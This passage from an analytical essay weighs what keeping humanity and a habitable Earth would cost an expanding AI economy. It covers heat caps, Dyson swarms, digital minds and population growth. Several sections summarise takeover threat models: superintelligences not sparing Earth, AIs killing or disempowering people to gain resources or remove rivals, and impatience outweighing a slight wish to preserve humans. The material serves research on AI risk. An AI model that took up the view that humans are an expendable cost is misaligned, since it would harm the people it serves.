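where *T*<sub>0</sub> is the normal surface temperature, about 288 kelvins or 15 degrees Celsius.

Earth reflects about 30 percent of the light that reaches it and absorbs the remaining 121,000 terawatts. If governments capped waste heat at 1 percent of that, *q* would be 0.01 and the warming would be about 0.7 degrees before climate feedbacks. The extra heat would be 2.4 watts per square meter, close to the 2.7 that human greenhouse gas emissions add now. Today's waste heat adds 0.04. So 1 percent is a fairly permissive cap, and a stricter one would make the human share larger. With a cap of 0.1 percent, present human energy use would take up about 16 percent of the allowance.

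Shulman points out that capturing 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth would provide a million watts per person, or about 10,000 terawatts in total. If nuclear plants supplied that much power, the formula gives almost 6 degrees of warming. Balbi and Lingam cite modeling in which a rapid rise of about 6 degrees is enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide.

Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed Earth anyway. Panels add heat only by absorbing light that Earth would have reflected. With perfectly black and efficient panels, each watt of power would add 0.3 watts of heat. The 1 percent cap would then allow about 4,000 terawatts, and the human share would fall to 0.5 percent. Real panels turn most of the light they absorb straight into heat, so they would lose much of this advantage.

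Nachtrieb and Smith set their heat limit at the boiling point of water, which Earth would reach in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 percent a year. *The Kelvin Limit* notes that Earth would become uninhabitable long before then. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, the planet would warm by 6 degrees after about 42 years. But Nachtrieb and Smith apply the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, 15 percent, to all the world's energy use. AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and starting from that smaller base would add roughly 40 years.

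### Sunlight on Earth and the whole Sun

Twenty terawatts is about one part in 10,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth, but that share is enough only if people live in sealed habitats. If human needs include a living planet, the human share of that sunlight is close to 100 percent.

If a Dyson swarm captured the Sun's whole output, the energy people use now would be about 5 parts in 100 trillion of it. Discussions of AI often use a much larger fraction, the one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light that Earth intercepts, or 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, and Earth blocks a disc with its own radius, *r*. The fraction is therefore π*r*<sup>2</sup> / 4π*d*<sup>2</sup>, where *r* is 6,370 kilometers and *d* is about 150 million kilometers. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times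 as much energy as Earth, which is roughly the inverse of this fraction.

The larger fraction, which represents the sunlight that keeps Earth habitable, is nearly 9,000 times the energy people use directly. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, compares it to $77 out of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. On the same scale, the 20 terawatts people use directly would be slightly less than one cent. That cent would support people in sealed habitats, while the $77 would support them on a sunlit Earth. Both amounts are tiny next to the fortune, but a provider willing to give up the cent might still refuse to give up the $77.

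Growth beyond the Sun would require other stars. Nachtrieb and Smith note that nobody can reach other stars faster than light, so the volume an economy occupies could grow at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. If the cost of supporting humans kept rising by even a tenth of a percent a year, it would eventually grow faster than output, and the human share would start to climb again.

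### Why money and energy give different shares

Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that world energy use has risen sixfold since the Energy Institute's annual review first appeared, while the world economy has grown fourteenfold. Over that period, a fixed amount of spending on human needs would have fallen to a fourteenth of its original share of the economy, while a fixed amount of energy for those needs would have fallen only to a sixth of its original share of energy use.

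AI could widen this gap, because some goods would become abundant much faster than others. Shulman imagines energy supplies growing a hundredfold or a thousandfold while the supply of thinking grows by millions of times or more. The price of a lawyer's time would then fall by a factor of tens of thousands or more relative to the price of toast.

Suppose an economy produces $10 of food and energy and $90 of cognitive services. Output of food and energy then grows a thousandfold and output of cognitive services a millionfold, while humans keep consuming the original amount of food and energy. At the old prices, total output is now about $90 million and the human share is 1 in 9 million. But cognitive services have become so plentiful that their price collapses. If buyers end up spending half their money on food and energy, the human share is a thousandth of that half, or 1 in 2,000 of all spending.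 That is 4,500 times the share at the old prices, although humans consume the same amount. Binder therefore measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP.

A good life could also become more expensive without using more physical resources. Binder accepts that human services will become expensive relative to manufactured goods, so a patient who insists on a human nurse may pay more each year for care that uses no extra energy. Land could also become more expensive if machines compete for it. By contrast, sunlight is free today, so GDP leaves out most of the habitat cost until somebody can sell that light for another purpose.

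Energy shares are also an imperfect measure, because more efficient machines do more useful work per watt. If a heat cap held Earth's energy use constant, output could keep growing as chips became more efficient, and the human share of money output could keep falling while the human share of energy stayed at 1.6 percent. A payer limited by the heat cap would still care about that 1.6 percent, because its machines could do more with the same energy as they became more efficient.

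### What could delay expansion into space

On Earth, the human share of energy settles at around 1 or 2 percent under a 1 percent heat cap, or about 5 percent at the rich-country standard. Binder's wealthy-American standard would take even more, about 200 terawatts or a sixth of the cap if energy use rose in step with physical output. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach the cap in about six years, and the human share could then fall much further only if industry left the planet.

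Shulman expects Earth's heat limit to push the AI economy into space. Computers don't have to be near the people who use them, so computers in orbit could do research and send back results such as drug designs. But power beamed down from orbit would still become heat on Earth, so even an enormous economy in space would not let people on Earth use unlimited energy.

Cost is one source of delay. Shulman says that resources beyond Earth have almost no value today because they are too expensive to acquire. Binder's doubling times don't show how quickly that would change, because the tables describe industries with air, water, roads and rich ores close at hand. Machines on an asteroid would need different methods, and someone would have to launch the first machines from Earth.

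Politics could cause a longer delay. Shulman describes the Outer Space Treaty as making space the common heritage of all mankind, but he leaves open whether that would stop anyone from building there. He worries about a country with a one-year lead. If its robots doubled every month, it would have 4,096 times as many after a year and could occupy the Moon and the asteroids before its rivals arrived. Rivals who saw this coming would have good reason to demand an agreement before anyone expanded into space.

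Governments might also slow growth for safety. Shulman suggests even enthusiasts could be content with an economy that doubles every year instead of every month. But a country that slows down has to trust others to do the same, and voters who expect faster growth to cure diseases would oppose a slowdown. Shulman has "reasonable hope" that the world would avoid the maximum speed, but doubts it would slow growth drastically. Binder thinks a complete ban would fail because some country would always be tempted to break it.

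While expansion into space was paused, an economy at the heat limit could get more energy on Earth in two ways. Taking all 20 terawatts that people use would give it 1.6 percent more. Raising the cap from 1 to 2 percent of absorbed sunlight would double its supply and cause roughly another 0.7 degrees of warming. There would therefore be much more pressure to raise the cap than to take the power people use.

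## What the reserved resources could otherwise produce

Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If solar panels turned a fifth of Earth's share into electricity, and a digital mind ran on 20 watts as a human brain does, that electricity could power 1.7 quadrillion minds, or more than 200,000 for every person alive. Leaving Earth as it is would mean giving up those minds, even though it would reserve only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light.

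### Why the two measures disagree

Suppose an owner holds *R* units of resources and sets aside *x* for people. If the owner wants to create as many happy minds as possible, every unit is equally valuable, and the owner gives up the value of *x* units however large *R* becomes. If each doubling of resources is worth the same to the owner, value rises with the logarithm of resources. The loss is then ln *R* − ln(*R* − *x*), which is close to *x*/*R* when *x* is small relative to *R*. Growth therefore shrinks the loss for an owner who values each additional unit less, but not for one who always has an equally good use for more.

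A commenter on the forum LessWrong called it a fallacy to assume that an AI that cares slightly about people would give them a small share of its resources. A commenter replying in the same thread agreed that a small preference for keeping Earth could be outweighed by the galaxies' worth of resources at stake, but would not describe that as caring enough to give up a billionth of its resources.

### Habitat cost as lost time

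A cap on waste heat would stop a fast-growing economy from expanding on Earth within a few years. To stay under the cap, machines would have to slow down or move into space before they were ready. Much of what the economy would lose by keeping Earth habitable is therefore time.

In a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI indifferent to life would use the Sun and the biosphere too, rather than spare Earth. He recalled that burning the living matter on a square meter yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there, though he had not checked the figure for years. If he is right, burning the biosphere would yield a one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunlight on the same area.

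Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that Soares should estimate how much an AI would gain. Christiano guessed that killing people would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. For scale, he noted that a trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible. Developing as fast as possible would wreck the climate and incidentally kill many people, which he thought was more important and more plausible than death from a Dyson swarm. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the machines by "more like a month than a year".

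The Sun will shine for roughly another 5 billion years, or 60 billion months, so an economy that began capturing its light a month late would lose one part in 60 billion of the total, which is within Christiano's range. Keeping Earth lit for all that time would take nearly 30 times as much light. For an economy that would spread to other galaxies, the delay would matter more than the light left for Earth, because one planet's sunlight is negligible compared with the output of those galaxies' stars, and If Anyone Builds It points out that more galaxies become unreachable over time.

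The estimate of a month depends on very fast growth. If machines could expand on Earth until their waste heat equaled all the sunlight the planet absorbs, instead of stopping at 1 percent, they would get 6.6 more doublings before they had to leave, and the surface would warm by more than 50 degrees. If doubling took twice as long in space, keeping to the 1 percent cap would delay them by 6.6 Earth doubling times. That is about half a year if they double every month on Earth, but nearly eight years at Binder's doubling time of 14 months. Eight years of sunlight is still less than two parts in a billion of the Sun's remaining light.

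These fractions stay tiny only if whoever gives up the resources cares as much about the distant future as about next year. An investor who discounts the future by 5 percent a year loses about 0.4 percent of its value from a month's delay, which is 240 million times more than one part in 60 billion. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons that a slight wish to keep people alive might not be enough. His example is an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million of the future's value from a month's delay. At a discount rate of just 0.0012 percent a year, the loss is already one part in a million.

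Greenblatt also expects most of the loss to come from delay, probably of less than a month. Preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry boiled the oceans would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take a trillionth. An AI willing to give up some resources for human survival might therefore choose a form of survival that leaves no habitat.

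Guarding against people could also take resources. Soares argues that a humanity capable of building one superintelligence could build a rival, and that taking people apart would be easier than watching them. A commenter on his post replied that several superintelligent police AIs for each person would need little compared with the energy that person's body uses. Christiano likewise thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources. But he thought that for weak AI systems in the middle of a conflict, killing most people might be the easiest way to win.

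Humans would see the output lost by preserving their habitat differently, because they live there. In *on eating the sun*, a LessWrong discussion about dismantling the Sun for its matter, one commenter says the real sacrifice lies in not immediately bulldozing Earth to make way for efficient industry, and sees no chance that a majority would vote to bulldoze it. Voters would be accepting a delay of some months to keep a habitat they already want to keep.

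### Keeping Earth lit inside a Dyson swarm

Keeping Earth lit would take at least one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light from a swarm of collectors, since that is the share that lands on the planet. A fixed gap in the swarm would drift out of line with Earth, so each collector could instead turn edge-on whenever it passed between Earth and the Sun. Because the Sun is 1.4 million kilometers wide, the clear patch at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometers across, or one part in 70,000 of the sphere at that distance. Most of the light that came through would miss Earth. Unless collectors farther out caught it, the swarm would lose about 30,000 times the minimum.

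That is still a small loss, but somebody would have to maintain the arrangement. Collectors that failed and drifted would cast shadows, and enough of them could unintentionally dim the planet.

Heat could be a bigger problem. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) finds that only a sphere of collectors beyond Earth's orbit could keep solar cells cool enough to work while life continued on Earth. Such a sphere would not block Earth's sunlight, but it would trap heat. A complete one would warm the planet by 140 degrees, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

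Peters's alternative is a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would generate 15.6 trillion terawatts, which is 4 percent of the Sun's output and about 780 billion times what the world uses now. It would warm Earth by less than 3 degrees, which would still require some way to control the planet's temperature.

If protecting Earth were the only reason builders left the other 96 percent, keeping Earth habitable would mean giving up most of the Sun's light. The design probably overstates this conflict, because the supply of materials in the solar system also helped to determine its size, and it already needs 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> kilograms of silicon. Builders who could direct waste heat away from Earth might also collect far more light without overheating the planet. But the share given up could change by many factors of ten depending on the engineering, and it would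 be as low as one part in 2.2 billion only if the engineering worked perfectly.

### When machines bid for land and energy

People could feel the opportunity cost long before anyone built a swarm, because the price of a resource depends on what other buyers could do with it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the world before the Industrial Revolution with the production function

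*Y* = *A* *F*(*T*, *L*)

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *T* is land and *L* is labor. Technology barely improved and land was fixed, as in Barnett's model, and population grew until people earned just enough to survive. In the industrial age, capital took the place of land in the function. People could keep building more capital, so labor became the scarce input, and its value rose along with a twentyfold increase in output.

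Machines that can do all the work make labor plentiful again, and land and energy could once more limit production. At first this might hurt few people, because machines would mostly need things that households hardly compete for, such as silicon, and everyone would enjoy cheaper goods. Later the machines would need more land and power. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* notes that a shortage of sunlight won't be what forces humanity to choose between wild plants and food, but an economy that could use every sunny field for computing might create that shortage.

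Suppose an economy grows by 30 percent a year, a household's income by 5 percent, and the price of land, food and energy by 15 percent. If the household starts out spending a fifth of its income on those necessities, they will cost all of its income after about 18 years. By then its income will have more than doubled, and the economy will be about a hundred times larger. These growth rates are invented, but they show how people could become unable to afford food while total output was still growing rapidly. The population could also shrink without anyone starving, since couples who can't afford space or schooling may decide to have fewer children.

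Trade would not necessarily protect people. Under comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky objects that this principle assumes the workers continue to exist. A horse can still pull a cart now that there are trucks, but its work may not cover the price of its hay. Similarly, people could have something to sell to an AI economy and still earn less than their land and sunlight would earn in another use.

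*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a first route to absolute disempowerment in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even as the economy produces more overall. If machines also use those resources more efficiently than people do, there is economic pressure to move the resources away from human uses. Some things might stay cheap, such as virtual worlds full of AI characters or drugs that make it easy to stay in pleasant states of mind, so a person could have unlimited entertainment but be unable to afford housing.

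Their second route is that markets stop serving people. As human customers command less of the economy's resources, firms switch to serving machines, which is more profitable, and let the infrastructure and supply chains that people need decay. Resource-intensive goods get more expensive first, and then some necessities disappear. This seems less likely as long as people have money, because firms today make wheelchairs and rare medicines for small groups of customers, and cheap machine labor should make small markets easier to serve. The third route is that financial markets become too fast and complex for people to take any meaningful part in economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

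Rising land prices would hurt tenants but could make landowners rich, and a state could tax land rents to support everyone. If machines can't easily do without land, landowners will receive a growing share of total income as land gets scarcer. Trammell's figure of 5 percent for land and natural resources would then be too low, and the tax would raise more money just as people needed it. The state's payments would have to rise with the price of necessities, since a fixed sum that buys a comfortable life today might later buy very little.

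### The acre argument

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a moral version of the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects the early years of an AI economy to feel good, with people out of power but enjoying their luxury apartments. But after the economy has doubled enough times, land or power becomes scarce again. He imagines the government, or the rest of the economy, beginning to see 10 or 100 people living contentedly on an acre as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run perhaps millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally superior.

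An acre is about 4,050 square meters. In a fairly sunny place, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square meter, or roughly 800 kilowatts for the acre. Panels that converted 20 percent of it would supply 160 kilowatts, enough for 8,000 minds at 20 watts each, which is about what a human brain uses. A million minds would get 0.16 watts each, so each would have to be 125 times as efficient as a human brain. Even perfect panels would power only 40,000 minds at 20 watts, so better panels alone could not support a million.

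Today's hardware is much further away. The $30,000 chips that Shulman compares to a brain draw around 700 watts each, so the acre could power about 230 of them. Physics seems to allow much greater efficiency. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so 0.16 watts is enough for about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> erasures a second, or some 50,000 for each operation such a chip performs. A computing center on the acre could also run a million minds as energy-efficient as a brain on 20 megawatts of power from elsewhere, but most of the opportunity cost would then come from using the power, and very little from using the land.

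Duvenaud's point holds even if the acre could support only 8,000 minds rather than millions. Each person living there would still displace between 80 and 800 minds, not counting the land needed to feed that person. A decent life now takes about 2,700 square meters per person, which at this rate could support more than 5,000 minds. An official who gave each mind the same weight as a person would find reserving the acre for people just as hard to justify.

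Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that AI systems would have little reason to squeeze people out. Reserving half of Earth's surface for humans would have a very large opportunity cost in absolute terms, but it would be "basically completely negligible" as a proportion of the solar system's resources, and space would be easier for robots to use. He also expected some agreement by then to guarantee people part of Earth.

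Duvenaud first answered that people already do this to each other. Many people favor property taxes because the taxes push older owners out of houses that are now too big for them, which makes room for young families. Such a tax makes owners pay for the opportunity cost of keeping their property. If machines make an acre a thousand times more valuable, a 1 percent tax on its value also rises a thousandfold, and an owner who only wants to stay there may have to sell. The tax could support people without land, but it could also force landowners out unless they received enough of the revenue back.

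Duvenaud also asked who would make the agreement. Monkeys in a forest beside a growing city might be safe if one government ran the city and valued them enough to protect the forest. If the city grows piecemeal, somebody will eventually live next to the forest, have more children and want that land. Wiblin measures the reserve as a share of the whole solar system, but a neighbor who owns one acre would double its land by taking another. The reserve will look negligible to whoever decides its fate only if that decision-maker controls a great deal or answers to somebody who does. Duvenaud concludes that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, which he also finds frightening. Wiblin thinks the powers that divide up space will need such coordination anyway to avoid fighting over it.

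### Digital minds as rival claimants

Duvenaud's virtual beings have a claim to the acre only if their lives matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom assume that the lives of suitably designed digital minds could. They use the term "super-beneficiaries" for digital minds that turn resources into well-being more efficiently than any human.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists several ways digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources. A mind that ran thousands of times faster than a brain could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Engineers would not have to keep that imbalance, so digital minds could also feel more pleasure. If well-being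 consists of getting what one wants, engineers could design minds that want something trivial, such as for there to be at least fourteen stars.

On the simplest utilitarian view, people should then give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. Many moral theories reject this, and Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise. But they argue that ordinary political principles cause trouble too. If every mind has a vote and digital minds are an enormous majority, they will control taxes and property law. If a basic income goes where it does the most good, it may buy a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human.

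*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that even if a large population of digital minds had a lot of well-being in total, that wouldn't show that any of them produced it efficiently. It adds that minds that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it, and that their lives could be worse than ours on theories that require a balance of different goods. The post also doubts that one conscious mind's greatest pleasure can be more intense than another's.

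The post also points out that Shulman and Bostrom give little argument that digital minds would need few resources to maintain. Their example equates the energy for one human month with that for ten digital years, a ratio of 120 to 1. If a decent human life takes 485 watts, a digital mind would have to run on 4 watts to match that ratio. If it used 20 watts, as the brain does, the ratio would be 24 to 1. A mind that needed one of today's 700-watt chips would use more energy than the person. These comparisons leave out the resources used to maintain a human habitat, which would make the human total far larger if people need a living Earth.

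The post replies that treating people equally doesn't require paying them all the same basic income. Disabled people in many countries receive benefits that others don't, and few people think this is unfair. A state could likewise pay humans more because they need more. This answers the charge of discrimination, but it doesn't solve the problem of scarcity. Public health systems that recognize special needs still turn down some treatments because the same money would give other patients many more years of life.

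The rival minds' claim to the resources may depend on whether they exist yet. According to some moral views, people have duties to those who exist but no duty to create new happy lives. The 8,000 minds that an acre could run would then have no claim before they were created, since not creating them would deprive nobody. Shulman and Bostrom note that the philosopher Nicholas Agar goes further and sees the claims such beings would have as a reason not to create them. Shulman and Bostrom think a strict version of the no-duty view has unacceptable consequences, such as giving no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Once the minds exist, the view doesn't protect humans against the minds' claims.

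A society that cared about both humans and digital minds could limit how fast digital minds multiply. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. To keep the welfare system from soon going bankrupt, governments would probably set quotas or require parents to put up money for each child. If such rules would be fair for humans who reproduced that quickly, they may also be fair for digital minds. Humans would then have to accept the same limits if they ever learned to copy themselves.

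## Whether population growth and enhancement would keep demand small

Total human demand is the number of people multiplied by what each of them uses. The estimates so far assume 8 or 10 billion people who each use no more energy than today's heaviest users. An AI economy could increase both the population and the amount each person uses. The population could grow because an AI economy might make children easy to raise, lives much longer and, if brain emulation works, people easy to copy.

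### Where the population is heading

On current evidence, the world's population will peak this century and then fall. The United Nations (2024) projects that it will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, 700 million lower than the UN expected a decade earlier. Women have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 around 1990, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024). A population holds steady at about 2.1 children per woman where few people die young, and at slightly more worldwide.

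Newer estimates are lower still. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN projects. A Chinese news report, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (红星新闻, 2026), adds that they estimate fertility at about 2.2 or lower in 2026 and expect the population to peak at 9 billion. Fertility was still falling in 219 countries and territories, and none showed a clear sign of leveling off. The two economists think very rich countries may end up with the highest fertility, but that even there it will be too low to replace the population.

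Few population projections go past 2100, but IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) projects 4.2 billion people in 2300 if women eventually average 1.75 children. Other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. At the rich-country standard of 6,300 watts per person, 15 billion people would use 95 terawatts, or about one part in 4 trillion of the Sun's output. Ordinary population growth over the next three centuries therefore poses little threat to the claim that human needs are bounded.

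### Whether large families take over

Some researchers doubt that low fertility can last, because people who want many children leave more descendants. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, build this into the UN's own forecasting model. The UN assumes that once a country's fertility has fallen, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replace that average with an equation that breeders use to predict how a trait changes under selection:

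Δ*f* = (*h*<sup>2</sup> / *g*) × (*θ* − *f*)

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, and Δ*f* is its change over five years. *θ* is the size of the family that the average child grows up in, *h*<sup>2</sup> is the share of the variation in family size that comes from genes, and *g* is the number of five-year steps in a generation.

*θ* is larger than *f* because big families contribute more children. If three women have zero, two and four children, the average woman has two, but the average child comes from a family of 3.3. Most estimates of *h*<sup>2</sup> from studies of twins and relatives in low-fertility countries fall between 0.2 and 0.4. Collins and Page use 0.3 and divide each generation into six steps.

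They also assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by events that occur independently at a steady rate. For that distribution, *θ* equals *f* + 1. The equation then reduces to a rise of 0.05 children per woman every five years, or one extra child per century, with no upper limit.

With this change, world fertility in 2100 is 2.21 instead of 1.82, and the population is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. Collins and Page put the chance that the population stabilizes this century below 5 percent. They cite Danes born in 1968–69, among whom the 8.8 percent with four or more siblings had 15.1 percent of the group's children by the end of 1994. (The parents were only about 26 by then, so some of the difference may come from starting early.)

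Fertility has since fallen faster than this model would suggest. In countries where the decline is already complete, fertility should be rising slowly, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found no country where it had clearly stopped falling. Selection could still be raising fertility by 0.01 children per woman a year. World fertility has fallen about three times as fast since 1990, so cultural change could hide the effect for a long time.

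In his blog post *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Robin Hanson doubts that selection will reverse the fall in fertility soon. He finds it suspicious that selection should do so now when it did not reverse the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome. A commenter who co-wrote the 2018 paper replied that anyone who expects a permanent decline has to explain how culture keeps overcoming selection, whose effect accumulates with every generation.

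One possible explanation is that children leave high-fertility communities. Suppose women in a devout community have three children each, or 1.5 daughters, and 40 percent of the daughters leave and adopt the small families common outside. The community's next generation then has only 0.9 women for each one in this generation, so it shrinks despite its high fertility. Selection for high fertility prevails only if some group both has large families and keeps enough of its children to grow.

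Such groups do exist, at least for a while. Hanson noted in Extropy (1994), a futurist magazine, that the Hutterites, a religious community, had averaged nine children per family for a century. A group of 100,000 people that doubled every 25 years would have 1.6 million members after a century and more than 10 billion after about 415 years. Duvenaud similarly says in the 80,000 Hours interview that neighbors of the Amish can ignore the difference in birth rates because it will hardly matter over 50 or even 100 years. It would matter for an arrangement meant to support humanity indefinitely.

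### What longer lives would add

In a population of constant size, the number of people equals yearly births multiplied by average lifespan. Roughly 130 million babies are now born each year. At that rate, the population would settle at 10.4 billion if everyone lived to 80, and at 130 billion if everyone lived to 1,000. At 10 kilowatts each, 130 billion people would use 1,300 terawatts, slightly more than a 1 percent cap on Earth's waste heat would allow.

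Even if nobody ever died, the population would stay bounded as long as women averaged fewer than two children. With 1.5 children per woman, each generation is three-quarters the size of the one before. A generation of 4 billion would have 3 billion children and 2.25 billion grandchildren, and all the generations together would never exceed 16 billion. With two children per woman, each generation would add another 4 billion people, and with three, the population would grow exponentially.

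Long lives could also change how many children people have. If medicine let women have children at any age and nobody died, even a seemingly very low birth rate of one baby per woman every 50 years would make the population grow by 1 percent a year. Each woman would have an average of 0.02 children a year, and women are half the population.

### What growth of 1 percent a year would require

If 10 billion people each used 10 kilowatts, about 60 percent more than the rich-country standard, they would use 100 terawatts in total. If that demand grew at an annual rate *r*, it would reach a supply *S* after ln(*S* / 100 terawatts) / ln(1 + *r*) years. The table shows the results for the same three ceilings as before.

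| Growth in human demand | Years to reach the 1 percent heat cap | Years to need all sunlight reaching Earth | Years to need the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent a year | 2,500 | 7,500 | 29,000 |
| 1 percent a year | 250 | 750 | 2,900 |
| 2 percent a year | 125 | 380 | 1,500 |

If the population grew by 1 percent a year, it would reach 17 trillion by the time people needed all of Earth's sunlight, and each person would have about 30 square meters of the planet's surface, oceans included. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would reach all three ceilings much earlier. After that, the human share of output would double every 70 years.

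Settling other stars would postpone the problem only a little. People can't travel faster than light, so the volume they occupy can grow only with the cube of the time since they set out. Its yearly growth rate is therefore at most about 3 divided by the number of years elapsed, which is 3 percent after a century, 1 percent after 300 years and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

There is roughly one star for every 250 cubic light-years around the Sun. If people set out today at the speed of light, every star were as bright as the Sun, and stars were equally common all the way out, then after 5,000 years people could reach stars with the combined power of about 2 billion Suns. Demand growing at 1 percent a year would by then require 1 billion, and a century later almost 3 billion, more than they could reach. The shortage would actually come sooner, because most stars are much dimmer than the Sun and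 our galaxy is a fairly thin disc.

In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson applies the same reasoning to income. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10<sup>3000</sup> in a million years, but the galaxy has only about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms. Growth in wealth must therefore end, and Hanson expects population to catch up. Fast-growing groups would push most people's income to near subsistence unless "strong central controls" prevented it, though he thinks these people would be basically happy.

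A commenter on the post objected that universal freedom to reproduce is unlikely, because people in charge will restrict reproduction wherever it causes them trouble. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) points out that Thomas Malthus's logic was sound but his forecast was wrong, because he extrapolated from an unusual period of rapid growth. Extrapolating today's falling birth rates for a thousand years could be wrong for the same reason. Although the arithmetic cannot predict what people will do, it shows that a promise to support every future human, however many there are, has no upper limit.

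### Children under a guaranteed income

Most parents today limit the size of their families partly because children take money and time. An AI economy could remove much of that constraint by providing childcare robots and an income for every child. Today's low fertility is therefore weaker evidence about population growth in such an economy than about growth over the next few decades.

In the 80,000 Hours interview with Duvenaud, Wiblin imagines that every human receives enough for a good life. He says some people will want very large families, and everyone else will have to support the children because they will never do paid work. He concludes that the scheme would probably need limits on reproduction or on which new beings qualify. Duvenaud agrees that unrestricted reproduction would be unstable in the long run. Natural selection would favor whatever qualified someone for the income under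 the government's rule.

He worries that a badly designed rule could trap people in a contest to have the most children. The clearest case is a fixed total that the government divides equally among everyone. If two groups start at the same size and one grows by 2 percent a year while the other stays constant, after a century the growing group receives 88 percent of the money, and everybody's income has fallen to about a quarter of what it was. The constant group has lost most of its share without changing its behavior, and its members could recover it only by having more children. If the government instead pays a fixed amount per person, nobody's income falls, but total spending grows with the population.

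A legal cap on population, such as one birth permit for each death, would prevent population growth directly. People who regard having children as a basic liberty will object, and longer lives would make the restriction harsher. With a cap of 10 billion and lives of 1,000 years, only 10 million babies could be born each year, about one-thirteenth of today's number. Officials would also have to decide whether to support children born without a permit. Withholding support would punish the child, but providing it would weaken the cap.

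Another option is to give each family a fixed endowment and let it decide how many heirs should share it. This respects the parents' freedom, but the consequences fall on their descendants. If every couple has four children, the number of heirs doubles with each generation. Even if the endowment could at first support a thousand times as many people as the family has, after ten generations it would provide only about enough for each heir to live on, assuming the family spends all the returns. Society would then have to let those heirs become poor or rescue them, and if families expected a rescue, the endowment would no longer limit population growth.

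Parents could also pay for each child in advance by posting a bond, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. This would protect other people from the cost, but it could restrict parenthood to the rich. The bond would also have to last as long as the child lives. If a good life takes $50,000 a year and investments return 2 percent after inflation, a permanent income requires $2.5 million. If growth slows and returns drop to 0.1 percent, it requires $50 million, which parents who could have afforded the smaller bond might be unable to pay.

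Of these, a bond seems the least intrusive while growth is fast, but only a cap guarantees a limit on population. Any rule has to cover everyone with a claim on the resources, because an exempt group that kept growing would eventually outnumber everyone else.

### Faster minds and more copies

Enhancement could raise how much each person uses even if the population didn't grow. Speed is the most demanding example anyone has worked out in detail. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a brain emulation's speed would take close to double the hardware, until it ran far faster than a human brain.

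If an emulation needs 20 watts at normal speed, like a brain, then running it a thousand times faster takes 20 kilowatts. Ten billion people running at that speed would use 200 terawatts, about one part in 1.9 trillion of the Sun's output and twice what the same number of biological people would use at 10 kilowatts each. On Earth, this would take up a sixth of the 1 percent heat cap. If each emulation instead needed 700 watts at normal speed, as much as one of today's chips, the total would be 7,000 terawatts, which would exceed the heat cap but still be a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

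Enhancement could even let people live on fewer resources. In the 1994 article, Hanson describes an emulation in a humanlike body 7 millimeters tall that thinks about 260 times faster than we do and uses 16 watts. Billions of them could live comfortably in one high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. The design relies on molecular-scale computers that nobody has built. If it worked, cutting everyone's power use from 10 kilowatts to 16 watts would offset about 650 years of population growth at 1 percent a year.

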